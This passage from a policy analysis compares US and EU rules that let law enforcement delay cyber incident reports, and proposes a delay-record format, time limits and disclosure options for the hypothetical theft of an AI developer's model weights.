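| Securities rule | Company or agency, then the FBI*; Attorney General | Request and FBI referral*; determination | SEC and company get the determination | Not set | SEC, after 120 days |
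| FTC Safeguards Rule | Law enforcement official | Finding that publicity would do harm | Company, which tells the FTC that the finding exists | Not set | FTC staff, for the longest delays |
| Telecoms rule, 2007 text | Investigating agency | Direction to wait, extensions, release | Carrier, and a shared reporting system | Two years for the carrier's breach records | None |
| Health rule | Official, or the company if the request is oral | Length of delay, or a note of the call and the caller | Company | Six years | Regulator, if it investigates |
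| California breach law | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Not set | None |
| Request to keep a bank account open | Requesting agency | End date; purpose* | Bank and FinCEN | Five years after expiry* | FinCEN, which must agree to state and local requests |
| Court order of silence | Prosecutor, then judge | Application and order | Company | Not set | Judge, before the order starts |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | National response team | Reasons for withholding a report, expected release date | ENISA | Not set | ENISA sees the reasons |

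The securities procedure produces the fullest account. The FBI asks the company for the date, time and time zone of its materiality decision and for the grounds and length of any previous delay, according to The Record's *FBI explains how companies can delay SEC cyber incident disclosures* (2023). The FBI then records the case on its form FD-1219, which several people in law enforcement must approve, according to Faegre Drinker's *DOJ & FBI Issue New Guidelines for Delayed Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2023). But most of this information stays inside the FBI and the Department of Justice. The Department's letter to the SEC must state how long the delay lasts, but the Department's guidelines don't require it to give reasons. From that letter alone, the SEC couldn't judge whether a delay was justified.

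The telecoms rule's shared log is the best of these, but the FCC's postponed amendments in the Federal Register (2024) could end it for phone companies. An agency would still put its direction, extensions and release in writing, but the version for phone companies omits the sentence that requires logging, which remains in the version for services that relay calls for people with disabilities. The omission may be a drafting accident, since the two versions are otherwise very similar.

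The amendments may never take effect. On 31 July 2026 the full appeals court threw out the ruling that had upheld them, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). The judges heard the case again in October, as Neenan (2026) reported in *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act*. For now, the 2007 text and its log still apply.

Carriers also keep their own records of breaches and notices, but the FCC's 2007 rule doesn't require those records to include a law enforcement agency's direction to wait. It also lets carriers discard the records after two years. In the Ding case, two years from the first theft would have nearly passed before any outsider could ask to see them. Keeping records for five years after the delay ends seems safer, and is in line with FinCEN's guidance and the EU's code of practice.

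None of the provisions in the table requires anyone to record who first suggested the delay. The securities procedure comes closest, because companies and agencies enter it by different routes.

### A model delay record

The sample record below continues the example of Alder AI, the invented developer that discovers a theft on 1 March 2027. It shows what the record would contain after the delay ended. The last column distinguishes fields that some existing law requires from those based on official guidance or on this comparison.

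| Field | Specimen entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | FBI, San Francisco. Supervisory Special Agent R. Marsh; duty desk number for confirmation | Law: health and FTC rules |
| Legal basis | Item 1.05(c) of Form 8-K; Attorney General's determination of 5 March | Inferred |
| Report postponed | Form 8-K filing due 8 March, all of it. Not postponed: warning to the hospital, sent 2 March | Guidance: Justice Department, for the parts covered. Rest inferred |
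| Harm from disclosure | The thief is attacking other companies with the stolen model. If he learns of the investigation before his arrest, he can move the weights to a server the FBI can't find | Guidance: Justice Department |
| Start and expiry | 8 March to 7 April, 11:59 p.m. Eastern | Law: health rule, for written requests |
| Facts known on 4 March | One model copied. FBI has located one copy; others may exist. Hospital's passwords replaced. Two companies under attack, both warned by the FBI on 3 March | Guidance: FBI, for the incident. Rest inferred |
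| First proposed by | FBI, by phone, 3 March. Alder had not asked for a delay | Inferred |
| Extensions | None | Law: telecoms rule |
| Release | Justice Department's written notice, 15 March, after the arrest. Alder filed on 19 March | Law: telecoms rule, for the notice. Rest inferred |

The agency should write the entries about its request, and the developer should write the entries about what it knew and did. Otherwise, one of them would be vouching for the other's account.

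**Requester.** The record should name the official who asked for the delay and give that person's telephone number and a duty desk number. In the CoPilot case, the New York attorney general had to establish whether the FBI had told the company to wait. With a name and number, a regulator can settle that question in one call. The duty desk number is needed because investigators change jobs, and someone must still be able to answer for the request.

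**Legal basis.** To fill in this field, the developer has to find out whether the request has any legal effect. If the request has none, a developer that finds out on the first day can still file on time, instead of discovering a month later that it has already broken the law.

The record should identify the postponed report, or the part of it being delayed, and give the original due date. It should also list the notices that must still go out, because permission to postpone one filing can easily turn into silence towards everyone. An agent who says "keep this quiet" has probably not considered others who need to be told, such as an affected hospital.

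**Harm from disclosure.** The entry has to describe what an announcement would cause, not how serious the theft was. A reviewer can't test a stock phrase such as "would impede an investigation", but somebody can check the claim in Alder's entry against the FBI's files. Alder's entry also makes clear that the reason for delay ends with the arrest, unless the FBI finds another reason. If the agency is itself a victim, as the FBI apparently was in the AT&T breach, the entry should say so.

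The written record should include the time zone for the delay's start and expiry, because a date alone can cause a dispute even when nobody is hiding anything. The one-day discrepancy over OpenAI's notice to Australia hardly mattered, but a day is a third of a 72-hour deadline. The Record reports that the FBI denies delay requests that lack the exact date, time and time zone of the materiality decision.

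**Facts known at the time.** The record should include a dated list of what Alder and the FBI knew, and what they knew they didn't know. This helps reviewers judge the decision more fairly, since they tend to judge old decisions by what came out later. If a second copy of Alder's weights turns up in April, for example, it will look obvious that Alder should have disclosed the incident in March. New facts should go into new entries, and nobody should edit the old ones. The list should also cover people who are still exposed, because the delay can harm them and they can't argue against it.

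The record should include who first proposed the delay. A company that wants to keep an incident quiet has an incentive to ask a friendly investigator for a letter requesting a delay. In a 2010 review of informal FBI requests for telephone records, the Justice Department's inspector general found that phone company employees had sometimes drafted the request letters for agents to sign. A delay that the company sought can still be justified, but reviewers should examine it more closely, and to do that they need to know who proposed it.

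**Extensions and release.** The record should give a separate reason and date for each extension, so the reviewer can see whether anyone reconsidered the delay or just copied the last entry. This prevents a delay from continuing without reconsideration, which California's open-ended clause allows. The record should also include the release date, to distinguish the delay police requested from any further delay the company chose.

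### Checking the record without exposing the case

Someone outside the investigation should get a copy of the record during the delay. When an agency asks a bank to keep an account open, the law already requires the agency to send FinCEN a copy of the request within two business days. An AI law could set the same deadline and require that the copy go to whichever office receives the incident report. If the delay covers only public disclosure, that office already knows about the theft, and the record only adds the reason for withholding it from the public.

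Sometimes even that is too risky, for example when a foreign intelligence service has stolen the weights and may be reading the regulator's email. On 4 March, Alder could instead send the regulator only a hash of its record, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single word gives a different one. After the arrest, Alder hands over the full record and the regulator calculates its hash. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the record since 4 March.

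Alder should add a long random number to the record before computing the string, so that nobody can guess the wording and check the guess against the string. Each later entry should include the previous entry's string, so that nobody can remove an extension from the middle without breaking the sequence. A developer could keep its delay record on the same tamper-resistant system as the agent logs that the October guidance recommends.

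All of this proves when someone wrote an entry, but not that the entry was true. If the FBI and Alder agreed on a false reason on 4 March, the strings would still match, so at some point a reviewer has to compare the record with the FBI's own files.

The most sensitive facts can go into a sealed annex that the agency keeps. For Alder, these might be the suspect's name, the place of the arrest and the source who found the server. The main record should state that the annex exists, who holds it and who may open it. It should also include the annex's fingerprint, so that the agency can't change the annex later without being detected. Courts already separate sensitive facts in this way. For example, one court revised the Twitter order to keep only the case agent's name secret.

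#### Who should read it

An inspector general, an independent watchdog inside a government department, can read the agency's files and question its staff. Through that access, the 2010 review found that the FBI had sent phone companies more than 700 letters claiming an emergency, many of which promised subpoenas that nobody had requested. Agents had also asked for records by email, by phone and on sticky notes, and the bureau later issued formal letters to cover records it already had. A company's own files could not have revealed all of this. But the letters dated from 2003 to 2006, so the full account came years too late to help anyone affected. The Justice Department's inspector general also has no general authority over local police.

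A court can demand evidence from both the developer and the FBI, but only if somebody brings a case, and the people harmed by a delay may never learn about it. An external auditor can check the developer's record against its emails and phone logs every year. However, the auditor can't see the FBI's files, and the developer probably pays for the audit.

Outside reviewers also need a legal right to the evidence. GovAI notes that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, produced useful lessons but were too limited in scope to settle some important questions. If a legislature adopted GovAI's proposed list of data that developers must preserve, it could easily add a record of reporting delays.

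It would make sense to divide the checking among several reviewers. The regulator can immediately check that every field has an entry and that the official exists. An inspector general can test the stated reasons each year, using a sample if there are many, and courts can settle disputes. For requests from state or local police, the state attorney general could take the inspector general's role. This division is inferred from each reviewer's strengths, and no existing law provides for all of it for delayed incident reports.

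#### Yearly counts

American law already requires judges to report on one kind of official delay. Under section 3103a of title 18, a judge who is asked to let police search a place and tell the owner later must report whether the request was granted, changed or denied, how long any delay was, and how many extensions followed. The federal courts' administrative office summarises these reports for Congress each year. Annual figures on delayed AI incident reports could cover the same details, plus how many delays the company proposed and how many reports were still late after the delay was lifted.

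The count should include refusals too, since a high approval rate may mean either that agencies choose their requests carefully or that nobody refuses them. The Justice Department's guidelines require written notice to the SEC only when the Attorney General approves a delay. Under the FBI's guidance, as The Record quoted it, the written determination goes to the SEC and the company together, and this seems to include refusals. If practice follows the Justice Department's guidelines, the SEC couldn't publish a complete count.

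When there are few delays, publishing either a range or an exact count can cause problems. Companies that receive national security letters may publish only ranges, the narrowest of which is 0 to 99, so a reader can't distinguish a company with one demand from a company with ninety. Few delays are known under the securities rule, so a range that wide would be uninformative. But if California announced that exactly one report was being delayed, a thief who had just robbed a Californian AI developer could infer that the theft had been discovered and that law enforcement might be investigating.

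Publishing exact figures a year late, and only for delays that have ended, avoids most of this. By then a delayed securities filing is public anyway. For reports that stay confidential, the states could combine their figures so that a single case doesn't reveal the company involved.

### Objections

The health rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) accepts a phone call first and a written statement later, so paperwork need not slow police down when a suspect could vanish within the hour. For an AI incident, the developer could email its note of the call to the official the same day and ask for corrections. The nine short entries take minutes to write, and in a case this serious the FBI will have most of the facts in its own file.

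The complaint is stronger against approvals, because the FD-1219 needs several people's agreement and an agent may struggle to reach them on a Sunday night. That difficulty comes from the number of people who must sign, so a rule could require the record immediately and allow the signatures to follow.

Developers are more likely to worry about lawsuits. The worry is reasonable, because a victim's lawyer could use a dated list of what Alder knew on 4 March and whom it had decided not to tell. A developer might respond by writing as little as possible, or by having its lawyers write the record and then claiming privilege. The law would have to make clear that the reviewers can see the record even if the developer claims privilege.

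The record can also protect a developer. Under the health rule, the company has the burden of proving that it gave every notice as required, and a dated request is the best evidence that it had permission to wait. Much of the material that could hurt the developer in a lawsuit will exist anyway in emails and chat messages. Confining the record to facts, without opinions about fault, would reduce the risk that plaintiffs use it against the developer. Lawmakers could go further and stop plaintiffs from using the record to prove that the developer caused the incident, while still letting them use it to challenge the delay. They could perhaps test this limit in GovAI's suggested trial of safe harbours for candid reports.

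A leak could do more harm than a lawsuit, because a thief could learn from the record who is looking for him and when they expect to find him. Sealed annexes and fingerprints protect most of the contents, but they can't hide the fact that a record exists, and a corrupt official who sees an entry from Alder will guess the rest. Still, one more reader at a regulator adds only a small risk to the existing ones, because the FBI, the Justice Department, and the developer's executives and lawyers usually know about the case by the time anyone writes the record.

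The hardest problem may be that officials will avoid making written requests. If a written request brings in an inspector general, an agent can hint in conversation instead, and the developer can act on the hint and tell nobody. The sticky notes in the 2010 review suggest that people under pressure do this even when a proper procedure is available. A legislature can't ban hints, but it can provide that a request changes no deadline unless the developer writes it down and files a copy on time. A developer that acted on a hint would then be late without an excuse, so its lawyers would have good reason to ask the agent for a letter.

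The sanction works only where a report is due, and today's state laws don't require one for most thefts of model weights. A duty to keep a delay record would therefore have to cover any request for silence about a security incident, even when no report is due.

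## How long a delay should last and what should end it

Most American delay clauses limit the initial delay to a month, but they differ on what happens after that. The securities rule lets a company delay disclosure for up to 120 days, or longer if the SEC agrees. California's breach law sets no limit. The frontier AI laws and the EU's code of practice have no delay clause for law enforcement requests, so a legislature that wanted one for AI incidents would have to take its time limits from elsewhere.

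### Existing limits

| | First period | Extensions | Who approves extensions | Maximum | At expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities rule | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, then up to 60 for national security | Attorney General | 120 days, unless the SEC allows more | Company files within four business days |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Up to 30 days | Up to 60 days, then no set length | Law enforcement official for the 60 days, FTC staff after that | None | FTC can publish the report |
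| Telecoms rule, 2007 text | Up to 30 days | As long as reasonably necessary | Investigating agency | None | Carrier notifies customers, with no set number of days |
| Health rule | 30 days if spoken; as specified if written | Written statement | Law enforcement official | None if written | Duty to notify returns |
| California breach law | No set length | None needed | Nobody | None | No expiry date; company notifies promptly once police decide notice is safe |
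| Court order of silence | Set by the court | Set by the court | Judge | None in the statute | Company may speak but doesn't have to |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | As long as strictly necessary | None needed | Nobody, but ENISA gets the reasons | None overall; 72 hours when waiting for a promised fix | National team passes the report to its counterparts |

Four of these rules use a 30-day period, but nobody publishes figures on how long investigators need. The only two known delays under the securities rule fit one 30-day period for F5 and two for AT&T, and two cases are too few to suggest a better number.

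The procedure for ending a delay matters most when a company would rather stay silent. A company that reported to the FTC has nothing left to do when the delay ends, because the agency already has the report and can publish it. But a phone company has to send the notices itself, and the 2007 rule doesn't set a number of days for doing so.

### Who has to act when time runs out

If the FBI asks Alder AI, the hypothetical developer, to delay a report and then forgets the request, Alder must still report when a fixed limit expires, whereas an open-ended clause like California's lets it stay silent indefinitely.

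An open-ended delay lasts until someone who wants disclosure acts to end it. Customers and investors can't challenge a delay they don't know about. Alder knows about it but may prefer to keep the incident quiet, and the investigator loses nothing by letting the delay continue.

Police have a reasonable argument for open-ended delays. Investigations don't run on a fixed schedule, and if police miss a renewal deadline, the resulting disclosure could alert a suspect after months of work. They can end a delay at any time but can't reverse a disclosure. Delay can also do permanent harm, though, because a company that learns of a thief only after he has copied its files can't undo the theft.

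An accidental lapse in the delay is easy to prevent. An AI rule could ask for renewal requests in advance, as the Justice Department does, and also require the developer to remind the agency a week before the delay expires, which would take one email.

Officials can also undermine a fixed time limit by renewing delays out of habit. The securities rule makes this harder by raising the standard over time. Eventually only a risk to national security justifies an extension, and after that only the SEC can grant one. The Department of Justice says its decision on the final period may cover less information than its previous decision. A company might therefore have to publish the date of a theft in the third month while still withholding how the thief got in. An AI rule could go further and require officials to consider at every renewal what the company can now safely publish.

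The time limit for delaying an AI incident report should depend on who would receive it. A confidential report to an authority rarely needs any delay. A warning to people at risk might wait two or three days while police work out whether the thief would notice it, but thirty days would be far too long for an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face. Public disclosure could wait up to 30 days, with one renewal of the same length, and anything longer would need approval from someone outside the investigation. These limits are judgements based on the existing rules, and a few years of delay records might show them to be wrong.

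Secrecy also tends to become less useful over time. Police may be able to seize stolen weights while the thief has only one copy on one server, but every week gives him more time to copy or sell them. The exception is when a foreign intelligence service keeps its copy on a guarded network, because a long delay might protect the source who found it. The securities rule's final 60 days fit that case reasonably well.

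### What should end a delay early

A delay should end by a set date, but sooner if the reason for it disappears, which can happen as early as the second day. Existing law recognises some of the events that might remove that reason.

| Event | Does existing law recognise it? | How soon disclosure must follow |
|---|---|---|
| The agency releases the company | Yes, in the securities, telecoms and California rules | Four business days for securities; promptly in California; no set period for telecoms |
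| Arrest or unsealed charge | Not as an automatic end. The Justice Department may end a securities delay because of it | Four business days after the Department's notice |
| Leak | Not as an automatic end. The Justice Department may end a securities delay because of it | Four business days after the Department's notice |
| A fix becomes available | Yes, in the EU Cyber Resilience Act, for reports a national team has withheld | Once the fix is available, from the team to its counterparts |
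| Someone uses the stolen model | Not in any delay clause. State AI laws require a report if the theft leads to injury or death | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California |
| New danger to third parties | Not in any delay clause. State AI laws have an emergency rule for critical safety incidents | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |

**Release by the agency.** Police should have to send written notice that the delay is over to both the developer and whichever office holds the incident report. Otherwise the developer could put off disclosure by claiming it never heard from the police. The office could also ask why the developer hadn't disclosed the incident after receiving the notice.

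**Arrest or charge.** An arrest doesn't always end the need for secrecy, since the suspect may have partners who still hold copies of the stolen material. A sealed charge doesn't make anything public. But once prosecutors unseal a charge that describes the theft, as they did when agents arrested Linwei Ding, withholding those facts no longer protects anything. A workable rule would end the delay one business day after an arrest unless the agency gave a new reason in writing. For any fact in a public charge, the delay would end immediately.

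A leak should end the delay only for the information that leaked. If a newspaper reports that someone stole Alder's weights, Alder can confirm the theft without revealing that the FBI knows where the copy is. The judge who narrowed the gag order on Twitter took a similar approach. Rumours are harder to handle because confirming a vague one can reveal more to the thief than the rumour did. Alder can decline to comment on a rumour, but it mustn't deny a theft that happened.

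A developer usually needs to respond to a leak within hours. Under the securities rule, a company can do this because the delay is optional and it may file at any time. The health and telecoms rules make the delay compulsory, so a hospital could have to stay silent even after the press has reported its breach, until an official withdraws the statement that triggered the delay. An AI delay clause should be optional so that developers can respond to leaks promptly. If police need silence after a leak, they can ask a court for an order where the law provides for one.

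Fixing the vulnerability behind an incident should end a delay only if the delay was granted because the vulnerability was still open. Once it is fixed, the developer can describe it without helping other attackers exploit it. But the fix doesn't recover stolen weights or make a planned arrest unnecessary.

**Use of the stolen model.** Evidence that someone is using the stolen model should trigger an immediate review, but it shouldn't end the delay automatically, because the thief's activity may be what lets police find him. The evidence may well come from outside the investigation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the EU code requires developers to monitor sources such as media reports and research papers, and to let users and other outsiders report incidents. These channels work less well during a delay.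 A security researcher who finds odd AI-written code in a hacked network has no reason to suspect a stolen model if nobody has announced the theft.

If third parties come into danger during a delay, they should be told, even if the public isn't. The emergency rule in the state AI laws doesn't ensure this, because it requires the developer to tell an authority, not the people in danger.

Under the Justice Department's guidelines, a company sends new facts only to the agency that recommended the delay, which may be the agency that most wants the delay to continue. An AI rule should require the developer to send the same facts to the office that holds its incident report, and should let that office ask for a review of the delay.

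Four business days can take almost a week if they include a weekend. That may be reasonable for a securities filing, which lawyers have to check against the latest facts, but it is too slow for a warning to people at risk, which the developer could have written at the start of the delay. A sensible rule would give the developer 24 hours after the delay ends to send that warning and four business days to publish an account of the incident.

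### What a developer can disclose during the delay

A partial disclosure defeats the purpose of a delay if it gives the thief information he couldn't have learned otherwise. A forced password change usually doesn't, because companies order them all the time, but an announcement that a leading AI developer's model weights were stolen would show him that the theft had been discovered.

#### Confidential reports

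A confidential report to an authority passes the test unless the suspect can read the authority's files. Sharing reports internationally means more people read them, but it could also help police control what those readers do. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows information sharing with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, the FBI could tell the AI Office directly why it wanted only a few officials to see a report, rather than relying on Alder to explain its reasons.

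#### Warnings to those at risk

Whether a private warning is practical depends mainly on how many people need it. Alder can warn one hospital by phone. F5 couldn't easily have warned all its customers without one of them telling a reporter. A warning is also riskier if the thief is inside the recipient's network and can read its email. A visit or a call to somebody's personal phone would then be safer.

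The warning can often leave out the theft. Alder can tell the hospital that its passwords are no longer safe and that it should check for unfamiliar logins. If the hospital later asks what happened, Alder can say that it can't yet discuss the cause, but it shouldn't invent a harmless one.

#### Technical indicators

Technical indicators are traces by which a defender can recognise an attack, such as the address of the attacker's server or the hash of a file left behind. A compromise that publishes these indicators without naming the victim or the suspect may protect the investigation very little, because an attacker who sees his own server's address on a public list knows that somebody has found it.

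Publishing an indicator that many attackers share reveals less to the thief. If he used a flaw that several hacking groups are exploiting, a general warning about the flaw doesn't tell him that Alder has noticed him. An agency can also send the indicators privately to network defenders, mixed with others from unrelated cases. Neither method helps much if the only useful indicator is a server that the thief set up for this one theft. Police then have to choose between protecting possible targets and continuing to watch the server.

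#### A shorter public filing

A company can sometimes avoid a delay by agreeing with law enforcement on careful wording. The Justice Department tells agencies that believe a disclosure would be dangerous to consider working with the company on its timing and content. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that a filing under Item 1.05 doesn't have to state whether the incident is over, whether the company has fixed it, or whether the intruder compromised any data. The company must still describe the material aspects of what happened.

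Suppose Alder reported only that an intruder had entered a system containing its technology and that the incident was material. The thief would learn that Alder had found the break-in, but not that an informant had told the FBI where the copy was. That might protect the informant, since the thief could assume Alder had found the break-in through its own logs. The limited report wouldn't protect a planned arrest, because the thief could still move the copy and leave. Investors might also complain that calling the company's most valuable model "technology" was misleading.

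Companies may be reluctant to file early because they fear lawsuits over facts that turn out to be wrong. The trade associations that want the SEC to drop or narrow Item 1.05 have also asked for a safe harbour for forward-looking cybersecurity statements (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). A safe harbour could encourage a company to publish an early estimate of its losses, but it shouldn't protect misleading descriptions of a past theft, because those aren't forecasts.

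New York's AI law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect public safety or national security, among other reasons. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The rule doesn't cover incident reports, but a legislature could extend it to public notices during a delay. Readers would then know that the account was incomplete, and a reviewer could later check whether the missing parts needed protection.

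### A theft on 1 March, clock by clock

At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, Alder discovers that an intruder has copied its best model's weights. The intruder also took the email addresses and passwords of staff at a California hospital. Alder's shares trade in New York, it sells the model in Europe, and it has signed the EU's code of practice. Its contract gives it five days to warn the hospital. On Tuesday, Alder decides that the theft is material. On Wednesday, 3 March, the FBI asks it to tell nobody, because an informant has located the stolen copy on a foreign server.

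| Report | Original deadline | Effect of the FBI's request | Latest lawful date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, if its new rule is in force | 4 March, 9 a.m. | None | 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| EU AI Office, under the code | 6 March | None | 6 March, to meet the code |
| Hospital, under the contract | 6 March | None, unless the contract has a delay clause | 6 March |
| Form 8-K, for investors | 8 March | None by itself; the Attorney General can postpone it | 8 March if he refuses; 13 April, 13 May or 12 July after one, two or three full periods |
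| Letters to hospital staff, under California's breach law | 31 March | Postpones them if the FBI determines that notice will impede a criminal investigation | No fixed date; promptly once the FBI decides notice is safe |
| California, New York and Illinois AI offices | None | Nothing to postpone | None while nobody is hurt |

The FBI's request can stop only one clock by itself, the one for the letters to hospital staff.

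The incident didn't trigger several other reporting deadlines. The intruder took no patient records, so the health rule doesn't apply. The telecoms and Safeguards rules don't apply either, because the hospital's staff aren't customers of a phone company or a lender. The theft didn't include Europeans' personal data or compromise a product sold in Europe, so European data protection and product security law don't require a report.

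Alder can't solve the securities problem by reconsidering whether the theft is material. Paul, Weiss advises companies to resolve doubts about materiality with investors' interests in mind, and there is little doubt that the theft of a developer's best model is material. The FBI should probably start the delay process itself, because Alder made its materiality decision on Tuesday and a request from the company may already be a day late.

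The informant's safety gives the Attorney General a plausible ground for a delay, although Alder discovered the theft on its own and could announce it without mentioning the server. If he is convinced that an announcement would lead the thief to look for an informant, he can grant the first 30 days of delay.

If Alder argued that a delay for the FBI isn't "undue" under the AI Act, it would have no official guidance to cite. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* points out that the Commission's draft guidance covers only high-risk systems under Article 73, not the reporting duty for the most capable models. Filing on time is safer. If Alder files on 6 March, its first update is due by 3 April, which could fall during the securities delay.

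A long delay would also overlap with Alder's regular financial reports. A large listed company normally has 40 days after a quarter ends to publish its results, so Alder's report for January to March would be due by 10 May. The Attorney General's determination postpones only the disclosure required by Item 1.05, so Alder would still have to write the quarterly report without misleading investors. It couldn't describe the theft of a model merely as a risk when one had already been stolen. If the lawyers can't find honest wording that keeps the theft secret, Alder may have to disclose it in May, even though the delay would have lasted until July.

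By the evening of 6 March, the hospital, the AI Office and perhaps CISA know about at least part of the incident. The FBI asked Alder to tell nobody, but Alder can legally withhold the news only from investors, the wider public and the hospital's staff.

### If the thief is already using the model

Suppose instead that on 3 March the FBI tells Alder that the thief is running the stolen model to break into two companies. The bureau has warned both and expects to arrest him on 15 March. The state AI laws still don't require a report, because nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. The other deadlines stay the same.

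The attacks make it easier to get a delay in securities disclosure, because the arrest would now stop a continuing crime. But they also make withholding information more dangerous for the companies he hasn't attacked yet. The Justice Department's guidelines don't explain how officials should weigh the risk to those companies against the value of the arrest.

At noon on Wednesday, 10 March, Alder learns that the thief has used the model to shut down equipment at an Illinois hospital, injuring a patient. The theft has now led to bodily injury, so it is a critical safety incident in all three states.

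| Report | Latest lawful date |
|---|---|
| Appropriate authority, if more people face imminent death or serious injury | Noon, 11 March |
| EU AI Office, if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure | 12 March |
| New York and Illinois | Noon, 13 March |
| Form 8-K, if the Justice Department ends the delay on 15 March | 19 March |
| California | 25 March |
| EU AI Office, for serious harm to health alone | 25 March |

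The FBI can't pause any of the new reporting deadlines, even if Alder learned of the injury from the bureau in confidence. The duties in New York's law apply in addition to those in other laws, so reporting to CISA or the AI Office doesn't replace filing with the state.

Alder may not be certain that the attack came from its stolen model, but that doesn't give it much more time to report. In Europe, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure is enough to start the two-day reporting period, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). New York's and Illinois's reasonable-belief tests work similarly. Alder can state its doubts in the first report and correct the report later.

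None of these deadlines requires Alder to warn the thief's next target. If the FBI can see who he is preparing to attack and warn them in time, continuing to delay public disclosure until 15 March seems defensible. The arrest is five days away, and a public statement that somebody is attacking companies with a stolen model wouldn't show a hospital how to protect itself.

The case for delay is much weaker if the FBI learns about targets only after the attacker has broken in. Police should then give defenders his server addresses and a description of his methods, even though he may notice. If that means thousands of recipients, Alder might as well publish the warning. The FBI could still argue that an arrest the next morning would protect more people than a warning that night, but it couldn't argue this on 16 March if the arrest hadn't happened and nobody could give a new date.
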